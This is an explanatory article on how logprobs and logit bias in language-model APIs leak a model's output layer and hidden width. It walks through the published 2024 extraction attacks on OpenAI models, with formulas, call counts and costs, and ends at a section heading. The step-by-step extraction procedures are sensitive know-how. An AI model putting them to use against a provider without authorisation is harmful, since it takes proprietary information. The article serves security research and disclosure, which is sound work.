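# What API-served language models reveal through their logits

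## How a language model's last layer restricts its outputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each item in a fixed list is to come next. Most users never have a copy of the model. A company runs it, answers requests through an application programming interface (API), and keeps the model's size, design and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) secret. Many of these interfaces have returned some of the model's probabilities along with the generated text, and those probabilities carry information about the network.

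Two groups published this finding independently in March 2024. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API fees, up to a change of coordinates that no observer can undo. The same data showed that the models' internal vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries respectively, which OpenAI had never confirmed. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) applied the same idea to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that its internal vector had about 4,096 entries. Carlini's team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, treated the leak as an attack and looked for defences. Finlayson's team, at the University of Southern California, thought customers could use it to check which model a provider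 is running, and argued that providers might want to leave the leak in place. Both papers rely on one fact of linear algebra that concerns only the last step of the model's computation.

### From a prompt to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, short strings that are often a word or a fragment of one. The vocabulary is the list of all tokens a model can output, and v is the number of tokens in it. Carlini and colleagues give v = 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models and roughly 100,000 for GPT-4.

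The service splits a user's prompt into tokens. The network passes these through many layers to produce a single vector h of d numbers, called the hidden state. The length d is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA family. Nearly all of the model's complexity lies in the layers that produce h, but the argument here applies to any kind of network that produces such a vector.

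The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W with v rows and d columns, the output matrix:

logits = Wh

The result has one entry per token. Each entry is a logit, an unnormalised score, equal to the dot product of the token's row in W with the hidden state. A function called the softmax then turns the v logits ℓ₁, …, ℓᵥ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓᵥ))

The logarithm of pᵢ is the token's logprob, which works out as ℓᵢ minus the logarithm of the denominator. To generate text, the service picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. (Notation differs between the papers. Carlini and colleagues write l for the vocabulary size and h for the hidden dimension, and they call W the embedding projection matrix; Finlayson and colleagues call it the softmax matrix.)

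Carlini's team knew of no production API that returned all v logits. APIs usually offer a top-k option, which returns the logprobs of only the k most likely tokens. The 2024 attacks worked with k = 5, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) puts the typical maximum at 20. Finlayson's team suspects that APIs limit their outputs mainly to save bandwidth, since a full output is large and costly to send, and possibly also to prevent abuse. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) treats the limit as a security assumption on which the business of serving models through APIs depends.

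A second option, logit bias, considerably weakens that assumption by letting the user add a chosen number to the logits of selected tokens before the softmax. The API then returns the k largest entries of the log-softmax of Wh + b, where b holds the user's biases. Developers use logit bias to ban a word or keep the output within a fixed format. OpenAI's version accepted up to 300 tokens per request and biases between −100 and 100. A large enough bias lifts any token into the top k, so the API returns its logprob.

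### The constant that the softmax hides

Adding the same number c to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. For example, the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (101, 102, 103, 100) give identical probabilities. Someone who sees only the probabilities can therefore learn the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

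For the same reason, logprobs are not quite logits. Each vector of logprobs equals the logit vector minus an offset, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and this offset changes from prompt to prompt. Finlayson and colleagues remove it with the centred log-ratio transform, which subtracts from each logprob the mean of all v logprobs:

clr(p)ᵢ = log pᵢ − (log p₁ + … + log pᵥ) / v

Subtracting the mean logprob from log pᵢ cancels the offset, because both contain it equally, and leaves ℓᵢ minus the mean logit. These centred logits work as well as the originals for every purpose below. The transform needs a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, because the mean is taken over all of them. Subtracting the logprob of one fixed reference token would also remove the offset, and Carlini's team uses that method.

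### Why many outputs have low rank

Suppose an observer sends n prompts and obtains the full logit vector for each. Write the n vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, with v rows and n columns, and write the corresponding hidden states as the columns of a matrix H, with d rows and n columns. The observer never sees H. Since every column of Q is W times a column of H,

Q = WH

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each column of Q is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of the hidden state as weights. The columns of Q therefore all lie in the space spanned by those d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d, however many prompts the observer sends.

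The rank equals d exactly when W and H both have rank d. For W, this means that no column is a linear combination of the others. For H, it means that the observer has sent at least d prompts and that their hidden states together span all d dimensions. Carlini and colleagues consider it very unlikely that either condition fails. Among the open models they could check, the equality held for all the larger ones.

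The set of all vectors Wh is the model's output subspace, which Finlayson's team calls the model's image. It has d dimensions, while the space containing it has v. With v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, the subspace has about 1/24 as many dimensions as the full space.

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two is small enough to check by hand. In this example, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and three prompts produce the hidden states in the first column below.

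| Hidden state | Logits | Logprobs (rounded) | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) | (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44) | (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 3) | (−1.92, −2.92, −0.92, −0.92) | (−0.25, −1.25, 0.75, 0.75) |
| (3, 3) | (3, 3, 6, 3) | (−3.14, −3.14, −0.14, −3.14) | (−0.75, −0.75, 2.25, −0.75) |

The third logit vector is the sum of the first two because of the hidden states chosen here, but any other prompt's logit vector would also be some combination of those two. For example, a prompt with hidden state (0, 3) would give the logits (0, 3, 3, −3), which is twice the first vector minus the second. In every output of this model, the third logit equals the first plus the second, and the fourth equals twice the first minus the second, so no prompt can produce the logits (1, 2, 3, 1). An observer who has worked out these two rules can calculate all four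 logits of a new output from any two of them.

The relation survives centring, as the last column of the table shows: −0.5 and −0.25 make −0.75, and so on down the vector. This holds in general because centring is itself a linear operation. If C is the matrix that subtracts from a vector its mean, the centred outputs form the matrix CWH, whose columns are weighted sums of the d columns of CW. Their rank is again at most d. (It drops to d − 1 in the special case where some weighted sum of W's columns has all its entries equal, since centring turns such a vector into zero.)

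In the table, the first two raw logprob vectors add up to (−4.36, −4.36, −1.36, −4.36), which differs from the third by 1.22 in every position. The offsets add one extra direction, the vector whose entries are all equal, so the three logprob vectors have rank three although d is two. Someone who skips the centring step can therefore overestimate the hidden dimension by one, but never by more.

Real outputs also contain rounding errors, so no column is ever an exact combination of others. Both papers therefore estimate the rank from the matrix's singular values, which measure the sizes of its independent components.

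### From a limit on expressiveness to a security problem

The restriction was known long before anyone used it against an API. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named it the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and regarded it as a defect of language models. They considered a table of a language's true log-probabilities, with one row for every possible context and one column for every token, and asked whether a softmax model could reproduce it. The answer depends on the table's rank. Shifting each row by its own constant changes the rank by at most one (the same extra direction as in the toy example), so if d is smaller than the table's rank minus one, the model must give a wrong distribution for at least one context, however good its earlier layers are.

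Whether the last layer's limit on rank matters depends on the rank of natural language, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues conjectured that it is high. Model widths at the time were in the hundreds, far below vocabulary sizes of up to about 100,000 tokens, and they thought it implausible that a few hundred basic patterns could generate every meaning by addition and subtraction. They also built a model that avoids the limit by averaging several softmax distributions. Because the logarithm of a sum is not linear, the resulting log-probabilities can have any rank. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test set, the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 47.69, against 51.1 for the best earlier model. This gain is consistent with the conjecture but does not establish that rank was the cause.

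Carlini's team writes that it discovered the method in 2020, in a blog post that accompanied its paper of the same title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The team saw no interesting use for the method until October 2023, when it realised that the method would work on the APIs then serving models such as ChatGPT. The combination of logprobs and logit bias made the attack practical, because it lets an outsider reconstruct the complete vectors that the rank argument requires.

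### What the observer can and cannot do

Both papers assume an outsider with ordinary customer access. Carlini and colleagues formally model the API as a perfect oracle, which takes a prompt, returns an answer and reveals nothing else. The outsider pays for queries and can choose any prompts and logit biases, but has no prior knowledge of the parameters and cannot measure response times or access the hardware. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts 120 studies of hosted models by type of adversary, calls this outsider the query-only user. It puts side-channel observers, who watch response times or encrypted traffic, in a separate class.

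Excluding side channels strengthens the results by showing that the documented outputs suffice, but it also leaves out some real attacks. Carlini's team cites work from 2020 in which an adversary on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. Physical access helps less than one might expect. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who reads a chip's power consumption without any noise. The attacker recovered an AES cipher key from fewer than ten recordings but could not extract a working copy of ResNet-18, an image classifier far smaller than a language model, even with 200,000.

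"Model stealing" can mean either recovering a target model's parameters or copying its behaviour, typically by training a substitute on the target's answers until it performs about as well. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the possible goals by difficulty. The easiest is a copy that does the task well. A harder goal is a copy that agrees with the target on realistic inputs, even where the target is wrong. The hardest, which they call functionally equivalent extraction, is a copy that gives the same output as the target on every possible input.

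A network's outputs alone cannot determine its exact parameters, because different parameters can produce the same outputs. For example, many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. If you double the bias and all the incoming weights of one ReLU and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. The last layer of a language model has a similar ambiguity, which is why the last layers of ada and babbage were recovered only up to that ambiguity.

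### Earlier attacks, and why they stopped short of language models

The first attacks on commercial prediction services used simple algebra. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked services that returned a confidence value with each prediction. For a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, that value is a known function of a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Inverting the function turns each query into a linear equation in the weights and the constant, so eleven queries are enough to recover a model with ten inputs. On Amazon's service, the team trained models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's and copied them perfectly, with 650 queries in one case and 1,485 in another. The attacks still worked when the confidence values were withheld, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

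Neural networks with hidden layers took longer to extract. Jagielski and colleagues recovered two-layer ReLU networks, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attack to deeper ones. The attack relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. As the input moves along a straight line, the output follows straight segments that meet at kinks, and each kink marks an input at which one unit switches on or off. For a point x and a small step s, the quantity f(x + s) + f(x − s) − 2f(x) is zero on a straight segment. At a kink, it is proportional to the size of the change that s causes in the switching unit's input, so it depends on that unit's weights. Measuring it for steps in many directions gives those weights up to scale and sign. A further procedure determines the sign, and the attacker then removes the recovered layer and moves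 to the next.

In this way they extracted a network of 100,000 parameters with about three million queries in under an hour, and the copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵. But the time needed to determine the signs grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), by Canales-Martínez and colleagues, introduced a polynomial-time method for finding the signs and used it to extract a network of 1.2 million parameters.

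Carlini and colleagues list five reasons why these attacks do not carry over to production language models. The attacks need inputs that can vary by tiny amounts, but prompts consist of discrete tokens. Language models use activations other than ReLU, and they contain components, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger. Finally, their APIs return numbers of limited precision, while the attacks depend on small differences between outputs.

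Later research has addressed parts of this list. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need for the attacker to know the number and size of the layers beforehand, but only for plain ReLU networks. Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, have no kinks to search for, so newer methods measure curvature instead (*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, 2026). Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, used curvature to recover single blocks from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with median errors below one per cent when the target computed in high precision. But they fed numbers directly into the block and read its output directly, which no API allows.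 They describe working back from a model's final outputs to a block's responses as an unsolved problem.

All of these attacks work through the model one layer at a time, starting from the input. The attacks in the two March 2024 papers start from the output, where only a softmax separates the output matrix from the published logprobs, and an observer can undo the softmax up to a constant. This method recovers only the last layer because the model applies nonlinear operations before the output matrix, and Carlini's team notes in its blog post that a single nonlinear operation is enough to break the argument.

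## Recovering every token's logit from a few returned log-probabilities

The rank argument requires complete logit vectors. Until early March 2024, a user of OpenAI's API could assemble one by sending the same prompt thousands of times, each time using logit bias to lift different tokens into the top five. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already used logit bias to recover hidden probabilities, mainly through a binary search that needs no logprobs. The two March 2024 papers describe procedures that need far fewer queries when the API returns logprobs.

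These procedures apply to the interface as it stood before March 2024. Carlini and colleagues report that after they disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs. A user on OpenAI's developer forum dated the change to 3 March in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. OpenAI still offers logit bias, but it now affects only which token the service picks.

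### Comparing each token with a reference

If an API returned biased logits, the task would be trivial. The user would add a large number B to the logits of five tokens, read off the five results, subtract B from each, and move on to the next five. This doesn't work with logprobs, because raising a token's logit also raises the softmax denominator. Write Z for the denominator after biasing and y for a returned logprob. A token i with bias B then has

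yᵢ = ℓᵢ + B − log Z

Z depends on all v logits, most of which the user doesn't know yet. However, every logprob in the same answer contains the same Z, so the user can eliminate it with the help of a second token. Call this second token the reference, r, and leave it without a bias:

yᵣ = ℓᵣ − log Z

Subtracting one equation from the other removes Z and gives the gap between the two original logits:

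ℓᵣ − ℓᵢ = yᵣ − yᵢ + B

For example, suppose B = 20 and the API returns −9.2 for the reference and −0.0001 for token i. The gap is −9.2 + 0.0001 + 20, or about 10.8. Without the bias, token i is therefore about 49,000 times less likely than the reference.

Carlini and colleagues print this formula with the sign of B reversed. Their version would give a gap of −29.2 in the example, which would make token i far more likely than the reference, although the reference is the most likely token. The equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues has the correct sign. With primes for probabilities under the bias, it reads

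log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ − B − log p′ᵣ + log pᵣ

This form gives the token's unbiased logprob directly, because a single call without any bias returns log pᵣ. The same call shows which token is most likely, and both teams use that token as the reference. The reference token stays in the top k as long as the user lifts no more than k − 1 other tokens above it.

Each call therefore yields k − 1 new logits, and a full vector takes v/(k − 1) calls. For v = 100,000 and k = 5, that is 25,000 calls for one prompt. With k = 2 the formula gives v calls, the same number Finlayson's team states for a top-2 procedure by Morris and colleagues.

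If B is too small to bring a token into the top k, the token will be missing from the answer, and the user can repeat the call with a larger bias. The method fails only for a token whose gap to the top exceeds the largest permitted bias. Carlini and colleagues found that, for most models and the prompts they used, every token was within range. A needlessly large B loses little precision. In the example, B = 100 would give the reference a logprob of −89.2, and the 32-bit numbers commonly used to store such values can still distinguish steps smaller than 0.00001 at that size.

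Setting ℓᵣ to zero turns the gaps into a complete logit vector, up to a constant added to every logit, which the softmax cancels. No choice of biases can reveal that constant in exact arithmetic, but *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers it from how computers round the sum of a logit and a bias.

### Using all k values in an answer

The reference token takes up one of the k places in every answer. Both teams also derived a formula that doesn't need a reference token, so all k places can hold new tokens.

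The case of a single token is the easiest to follow. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, works with the token's odds, p/(1 − p), which equal exp(ℓᵢ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all other tokens. A bias of B on token i multiplies the numerator by exp(B) and leaves the denominator alone. The unbiased odds are therefore

pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) = exp(−B) · p′ᵢ/(1 − p′ᵢ)

One returned logprob is enough to calculate the right-hand side, so a user can recover any token with exactly one call.

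The same reasoning covers k tokens with the same bias. Let S be the sum of their k biased probabilities, which leaves 1 − S for the rest of the vocabulary. Removing the bias shrinks the share of each lifted token by the factor exp(−B) and doesn't touch the rest. Dividing by the new total gives

pᵢ = exp(−B) · p′ᵢ / (1 − S + exp(−B) · S)

A full vector now takes v/k calls, or 20,000 in place of 25,000.

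In practice this saving disappears. A large bias gives the lifted tokens almost all of the probability, so S is close to 1. The comparison between the lifted tokens and the others depends entirely on 1 − S, which is then so small that rounding destroys most of its precision. In the earlier example, with only token i lifted by B = 20, an API that rounds logprobs to four decimals returns −0.0001, which could stand for anything between −0.00015 and −0.00005. The formula then puts the token's unbiased logprob anywhere from −11.2 to −10.1, whereas the reference-token method finds the gap to within 0.0001 from equally rounded numbers. With B = 40 and 32-bit arithmetic, the returned logprob would be exactly zero, and the formula would give token i a probability of one.

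A smaller B avoids the cancellation but may not bring the token into the top k, so the best bias depends on the logit the user is trying to find. Carlini and colleagues mention two solutions from other researchers. Chiu's program openlogprobs starts with a low bias for the whole vocabulary, then keeps raising it for the tokens that haven't appeared yet until all of them have. Hayase and colleagues already had a rough estimate of each logprob from their application, and used its negative as the bias. This gives the token about as much weight as all the others together, so its biased probability is near one half and 1 − S is no longer small.

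Sometimes the user can't fully control the biases or the selection of returned tokens. Carlini and colleagues also give a general method for this situation. If bⱼ is the bias on token j in some call, then a returned logprob yᵢ implies

exp(b₁)exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(bᵥ)exp(ℓᵥ) = exp(bᵢ − yᵢ)exp(ℓᵢ)

This equation is linear in the unknowns exp(ℓ₁), …, exp(ℓᵥ). With v − 1 independent equations and one logit set to zero, the user can solve for all the others. More answers make the system overdetermined, and a least-squares fit reduces the error.

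Not everyone needs the whole vocabulary, since a small number of tokens often holds most of the probability. Finlayson describes a variant that works down the ranking. The user gives a negative bias, −B, to all tokens with known logprobs, so that the next k tokens move up into the answer. If the known tokens have a total unbiased probability of P, each new token has

pᵢ = p′ᵢ · (1 − P + exp(−B) · P)

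Under OpenAI's limit of 300 biased tokens per request, this variant would have stopped after the 305 most likely tokens. It also becomes less accurate as P approaches 1, because the remaining probability is then a small difference that contains the errors in all the values collected so far.

### A single logprob and a bias of minus one

Carlini and colleagues also considered how tightly a provider would have to restrict the API to prevent this recovery. They imagined one that returns the logprob of only the most likely token and allows just two biases, 0 and −1. The methods above fail on this API because the user can't raise a chosen token's logit to make the API return its logprob. But the user can lower the logit of a token t, which frees some probability for all the other tokens and slightly raises the logprob of the top token.

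Let N be the softmax denominator without any bias and p the probability of token t. The token contributes pN to the denominator. A bias of −1 reduces this contribution to pN/e, so the new denominator is N(1 − (1 − 1/e)p). The top token's own logit is the same in both calls. If its logprob is y without the bias and y′ with it, then

y − y′ = log(1 − (1 − 1/e)p)

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

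The result is the token's probability, although the paper's main text calls it a logprob. The user takes its logarithm as a last step to get the logprob. The method requires one call per token, plus one call per prompt without bias.

This method also loses numerical precision for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 raises the top token's logprob by about 0.0063, which is easy to measure. A token with a probability of one in a million raises it by only about 0.0000006. A 32-bit floating-point number near −1 changes in steps of roughly 0.0000001, so the estimate has barely one reliable digit, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred million causes no measurable change. In a vocabulary of 100,000, the average probability is 0.00001, and most tokens are far below it because a few take up most of the total.

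Carlini and colleagues tested the three methods by comparing the logit vectors they recovered with the true ones:

| Method | Logprobs returned | Average precision (bits) | Calls per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| All five values, no reference | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 or 0 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, so the reference-token method recovered the logits almost perfectly. The method without a reference should have needed 0.2 calls per logit, but it needed more than three times as many because the team had to adjust the bias and repeat calls whenever the calculation became unstable. The top-1 method's six bits of precision correspond to an accuracy of about one part in seventy, and the team notes that this method may need additional calls to match the others. For its attacks on OpenAI's models,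 the team chose the reference-token method, which was the most precise and the cheapest.

### Reading several positions in one call

The 25,000 calls cover a single prompt, and the rank argument requires at least d prompts. Carlini and colleagues count tokens and calls separately because most APIs charge by the token and also limit how often a customer can make calls. The shortest possible call uses one prompt token and one output token. In the reference-token method it yields four logits, at half a token each. But gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens of overhead to every call, so four logits took nine tokens, or 2.25 tokens each.

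One remedy is to collect several vectors per call. OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for the tokens of the user's prompt, so a long prompt gave results for each of its prefixes. OpenAI removed this feature in 2023, after which users could see logprobs only for tokens the model generated. Carlini and colleagues therefore made the model generate a text they knew in advance.

They pick a token x and give it a large bias B, so that the model outputs x again and again. Four other tokens get a smaller bias, B′, which is just enough to bring them into the top five. The API returns five logprobs at every position of the output. These belong to the original prompt, then to the prompt followed by one x, then to the prompt followed by two, and so on. Each of these texts produces its own hidden state and so counts as a separate prompt. Token x serves as the reference, and since it now has a bias too,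 the formula becomes

ℓₓ − ℓᵢ = yₓ − yᵢ − (B − B′)

The user then repeats the call with the next four tokens. The output is the same row of x's, so the new logits come from the same series of prompts.

A call with m positions returns 4m logits and uses m + 8 tokens, including overhead. For m = 10, that is 18 tokens for 40 logits, or 0.45 tokens per logit, a fifth of the tokens per logit in a single-position call. As m grows, the number of tokens per logit approaches 0.25, and the number of calls per logit falls as 1/(4m).

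B′ is hard to choose because one value has to work at all m positions. If it is too small, the four tokens don't reach the top five. If it is too large, one of them may overtake x, and every later position then follows different text.

### When the same call gives different answers

All of these methods combine numbers from thousands of calls and assume that the same call always returns the same result. Finlayson's team found that OpenAI's API could return different results for the same call, and modelled it as picking at random from a set of slightly different output distributions. This could happen if the provider runs several copies of a model on different hardware, with small differences in the arithmetic. A user who ignored the problem would combine values from different distributions into a vector that matches none of them.

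To find out which copy has answered, the user leaves the two most likely tokens, r and s, without a bias. The difference between their logprobs doesn't depend on the biases of the other tokens, because the denominator cancels:

log p′ᵣ − log p′ₛ = log pᵣ − log pₛ

The copies compute slightly different logits, so the user can tell which answers came from the same copy and combine only those.

The two unbiased tokens leave k − 2 places for new ones, so a full vector takes v/(k − 2) batches. Any particular copy handles about one call in n, so each batch takes n calls on average, and the full vector takes nv/(k − 2) calls. With n = 4, k = 5 and v = 100,000, that is about 133,000 calls, more than five times as many as for an API that always returns the same result.

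The label is useful only if the set of copies is small and fixed. If the API added new random noise in every call, no label would recur. Two copies also couldn't be told apart if their labels agreed to the last returned digit.

### A shortcut through the output subspace

The methods above treat each of the v logits as a separate unknown. Finlayson and colleagues use the softmax bottleneck to avoid recovering most of them directly. Once the user has collected d linearly independent full outputs, every later output is a weighted sum of them. For a new prompt, the user recovers only about d logits by one of the methods above, solves for the weights, and calculates the remaining logits from the stored outputs.

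The model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two from the previous section can illustrate this. Suppose that the user has already recovered the full outputs (1, 2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 3, 3). Relative to the first token, they are (0, 1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1, 1). For a new prompt, the user measures only the first three tokens and finds that the second and third each exceed the first by 3. The weights a and b must then satisfy

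a − b = 3
2a + b = 3

The solution is a = 2 and b = −1, so the fourth token's logit relative to the first is 2 · (−1) − 1 · 1 = −3. The user has found it without making a call for that token.

Finlayson's team states that d values are enough. As the example shows, the calculation uses d differences from a reference token, so it strictly requires d + 1 values. The extra value makes no practical difference for a large model.

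The team estimated the number of calls for a model similar to gpt-3.5-turbo, with v = 100,000, d = 4,096, k = 5 and, for the API with random answers, n = 4:

| Method | Formula | Calls per full output |
|---|---|---|
| k tokens per call, no reference | v/k | 20,000 |
| Reference token | v/(k − 1) | 25,000 |
| Reference pair, n copies | nv/(k − 2) | 133,000 |
| Shortcut, after preparation | proportional to d | 800 |

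The figure of 800 calls holds only if every call yields five new values. With the more stable reference-token method, the shortcut would take 1,024 calls, about 24 times fewer than the 25,000 needed for a full recovery. The ratio v/d determines the gain. Finlayson's team puts this ratio at about 100 for Pythia-70m, a small open model.

The preparation is expensive by comparison. Recovering 4,096 full outputs at 25,000 calls each takes about 102 million calls, which the team priced at $512, or $2,724 if the API answers from four copies. This is worthwhile only for someone who needs more than d further outputs, for example to train a copy of the model on its full distributions. But one user could collect the stored outputs and share them with everyone else, as long as the provider leaves the output matrix unchanged.

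The shortcut requires already knowing d and the subspace, so it can't be used to find either. It is also sensitive to errors, because some directions of the subspace contribute very little to typical outputs, and small errors along those directions can grow considerably when the user solves thousands of equations at once. Finlayson and colleagues give the algebra and the number of calls for this step, but no measured accuracy. Recovering somewhat more than d + 1 values and fitting the weights by least squares would reduce the error with a modest number of extra calls.

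## Measuring the hidden dimension

A user who can recover logits can find the hidden dimension, d, with a standard calculation. The logit vectors from many prompts form a matrix Q whose rank, the number of independent directions it contains, is d. Rounding errors would make a literal count of independent columns keep rising with every prompt.

### Counting directions

Carlini and colleagues use the following procedure:

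1. Send n different random prompts, with n larger than d.
2. Put the n logit vectors side by side to form Q.
3. Compute the singular values of Q and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next one and find the largest ratio. The number of values before that gap is the estimate of d.

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components. Each component is one fixed pattern of logits multiplied by a weight for each prompt, and its singular value measures its overall size. Suppose five prompts give the singular values 310, 120, 41, 0.003 and 0.002. The ratios between neighbours are about 2.6, 2.9, 13,700 and 1.5. The largest ratio comes after the third value, so the estimate is d = 3, where the first three components come from the model and the other two are rounding errors.

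Ratios work better than differences here. The largest difference in the example is 190, between the first and second values, which would wrongly suggest d = 1. Genuine components vary a lot in size, but rounding errors are usually orders of magnitude smaller than any of them.

The user doesn't know d in advance and so can't be sure that n is large enough. Carlini's team tested different numbers of prompts on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, so there was no gap. Beyond 2,048, each extra prompt added only a tiny singular value. Finlayson and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule, which is to collect outputs until the rank stops growing. They found that about d + 1,000 outputs are enough.

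### How many calls it takes

The user doesn't need complete logit vectors to find d. Using the logits of only some tokens is equivalent to keeping those tokens' rows of W and dropping the rest. The smaller matrix still has d columns, and if it has more than d rows, its rank is almost certainly still d. With d rows or fewer, the number of tokens would limit the rank, and the user would again see no gap.

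In the reference-token method, the reference is the most likely token for each prompt, so it differs between prompts. The user must therefore convert all the vectors to one common reference token by subtracting that token's value in each vector from all of the vector's entries. Otherwise the offsets can raise the measured dimension by one.

For d = 2,048, about 2,100 prompts and 2,100 tokens leave a small margin over d. This requires 4.4 million logits, or about 1.1 million calls at four logits per call. Recovering every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens for the same prompts would take about 26 million calls. Reading several positions in one call reduces both call counts.

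Doubling the width quadruples the number of calls, because the numbers of prompts and tokens both grow with d. The largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288, according to the web page *hidden dimension*. Measuring that width with the same margin would take about 40 million single-position calls.

### Checks on models of known width

Carlini's team tested the procedure on six open models:

| Model | Actual width | Measured width |
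|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Finlayson's team tested smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024, using one-token prompts that each contained a different token. For every model, the singular values dropped exactly at the hidden dimension, d.

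Storing the weights at lower precision didn't affect the result either. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width from LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, using the same number of queries. This is expected from the rank argument, since rounding the entries of W changes their values slightly but leaves the matrix with d columns.

The one large error is for GPT-2 Small. To find its cause, the team collected the model's hidden states for 10,000 queries and computed their singular values directly. At the default precision, the hidden states varied in only 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic, they varied in all 768, but roughly a dozen of these directions were much weaker than the rest. Rounding errors had masked the weak directions at the default precision.

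The procedure had therefore correctly counted the directions that the model used to a measurable extent. An outside user would still have reported the wrong width, and couldn't have repeated the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic on the provider's servers. A provider can also deliberately make the measurement wrong by adding artificial dimensions to the outputs.

### Readings that are one too low

The readings for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B are each one below the true width. In their blog post, Carlini and colleagues attribute the reading of 2,047 to the type of normalisation in the model. Most language models rescale the hidden state just before the output matrix. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so they sum to zero and the vector loses one dimension.

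However, an appendix to the paper explains that this loss shouldn't normally reduce the rank. LayerNorm usually ends by adding a fixed vector, the bias, and all the models the team surveyed used one. With d = 2, for example, the only possible hidden states after centring and rescaling are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which lie on one line. Adding a bias of (1, 0) turns them into (2, −1) and (0, 1), which are linearly independent, so the rank is two again. The appendix names GPT-2 Small as the only exception to full rank.

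The two explanations are compatible if the bias contributes very little in the missing direction. The last singular value would then exist but could lie so close to the rounding errors that the largest ratio falls one place early. Carlini's team doesn't report a test of this, and the measurements don't settle it. Both LLaMA models, which use a variant without centring, gave the full width. But so did Pythia-6.9B, which uses LayerNorm, and all the differences are within the stated error of ±1. (The team later used the lost dimension to detect which type of normalisation a model has.)

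An error of one rarely matters, because designers choose widths that suit computer hardware. Anyone who measures 2,047 can safely assume the true width is 2,048. Rounding to the nearest common width is much less reliable when the measurement is hundreds away from it.

### Five OpenAI models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

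| Model | Measured width | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five measurements were exactly right. This is the strongest evidence for the method, since the team had to work within the real API's restrictions. The team published the first three widths because OpenAI had since retired those models, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request. The limits on the number of calls don't reveal the two withheld widths, since by the estimate above, 40 million calls would be enough for any width up to about 12,000.

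A customer could have guessed two of the published numbers before the measurement confirmed them. OpenAI also sold embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, under the names ada and babbage. In the forum thread *What version of GPT is `text-embedding-ada-002` based on?*, a user lists their vector lengths as 1,024 and 2,048.

### The estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo

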